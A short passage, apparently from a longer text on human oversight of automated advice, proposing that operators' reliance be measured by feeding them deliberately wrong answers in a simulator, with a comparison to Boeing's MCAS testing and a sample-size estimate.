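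It could also measure how much the operators rely on the advice by giving them wrong answers in a simulator, which is close to the test Boeing omitted for MCAS. If the operators caught 90% of the wrong answers, it could measure that rate to within about 3.4 percentage points with 300 trials. They would probably catch more in the simulator than on a quiet night shift, because they would expect something to go wrong.
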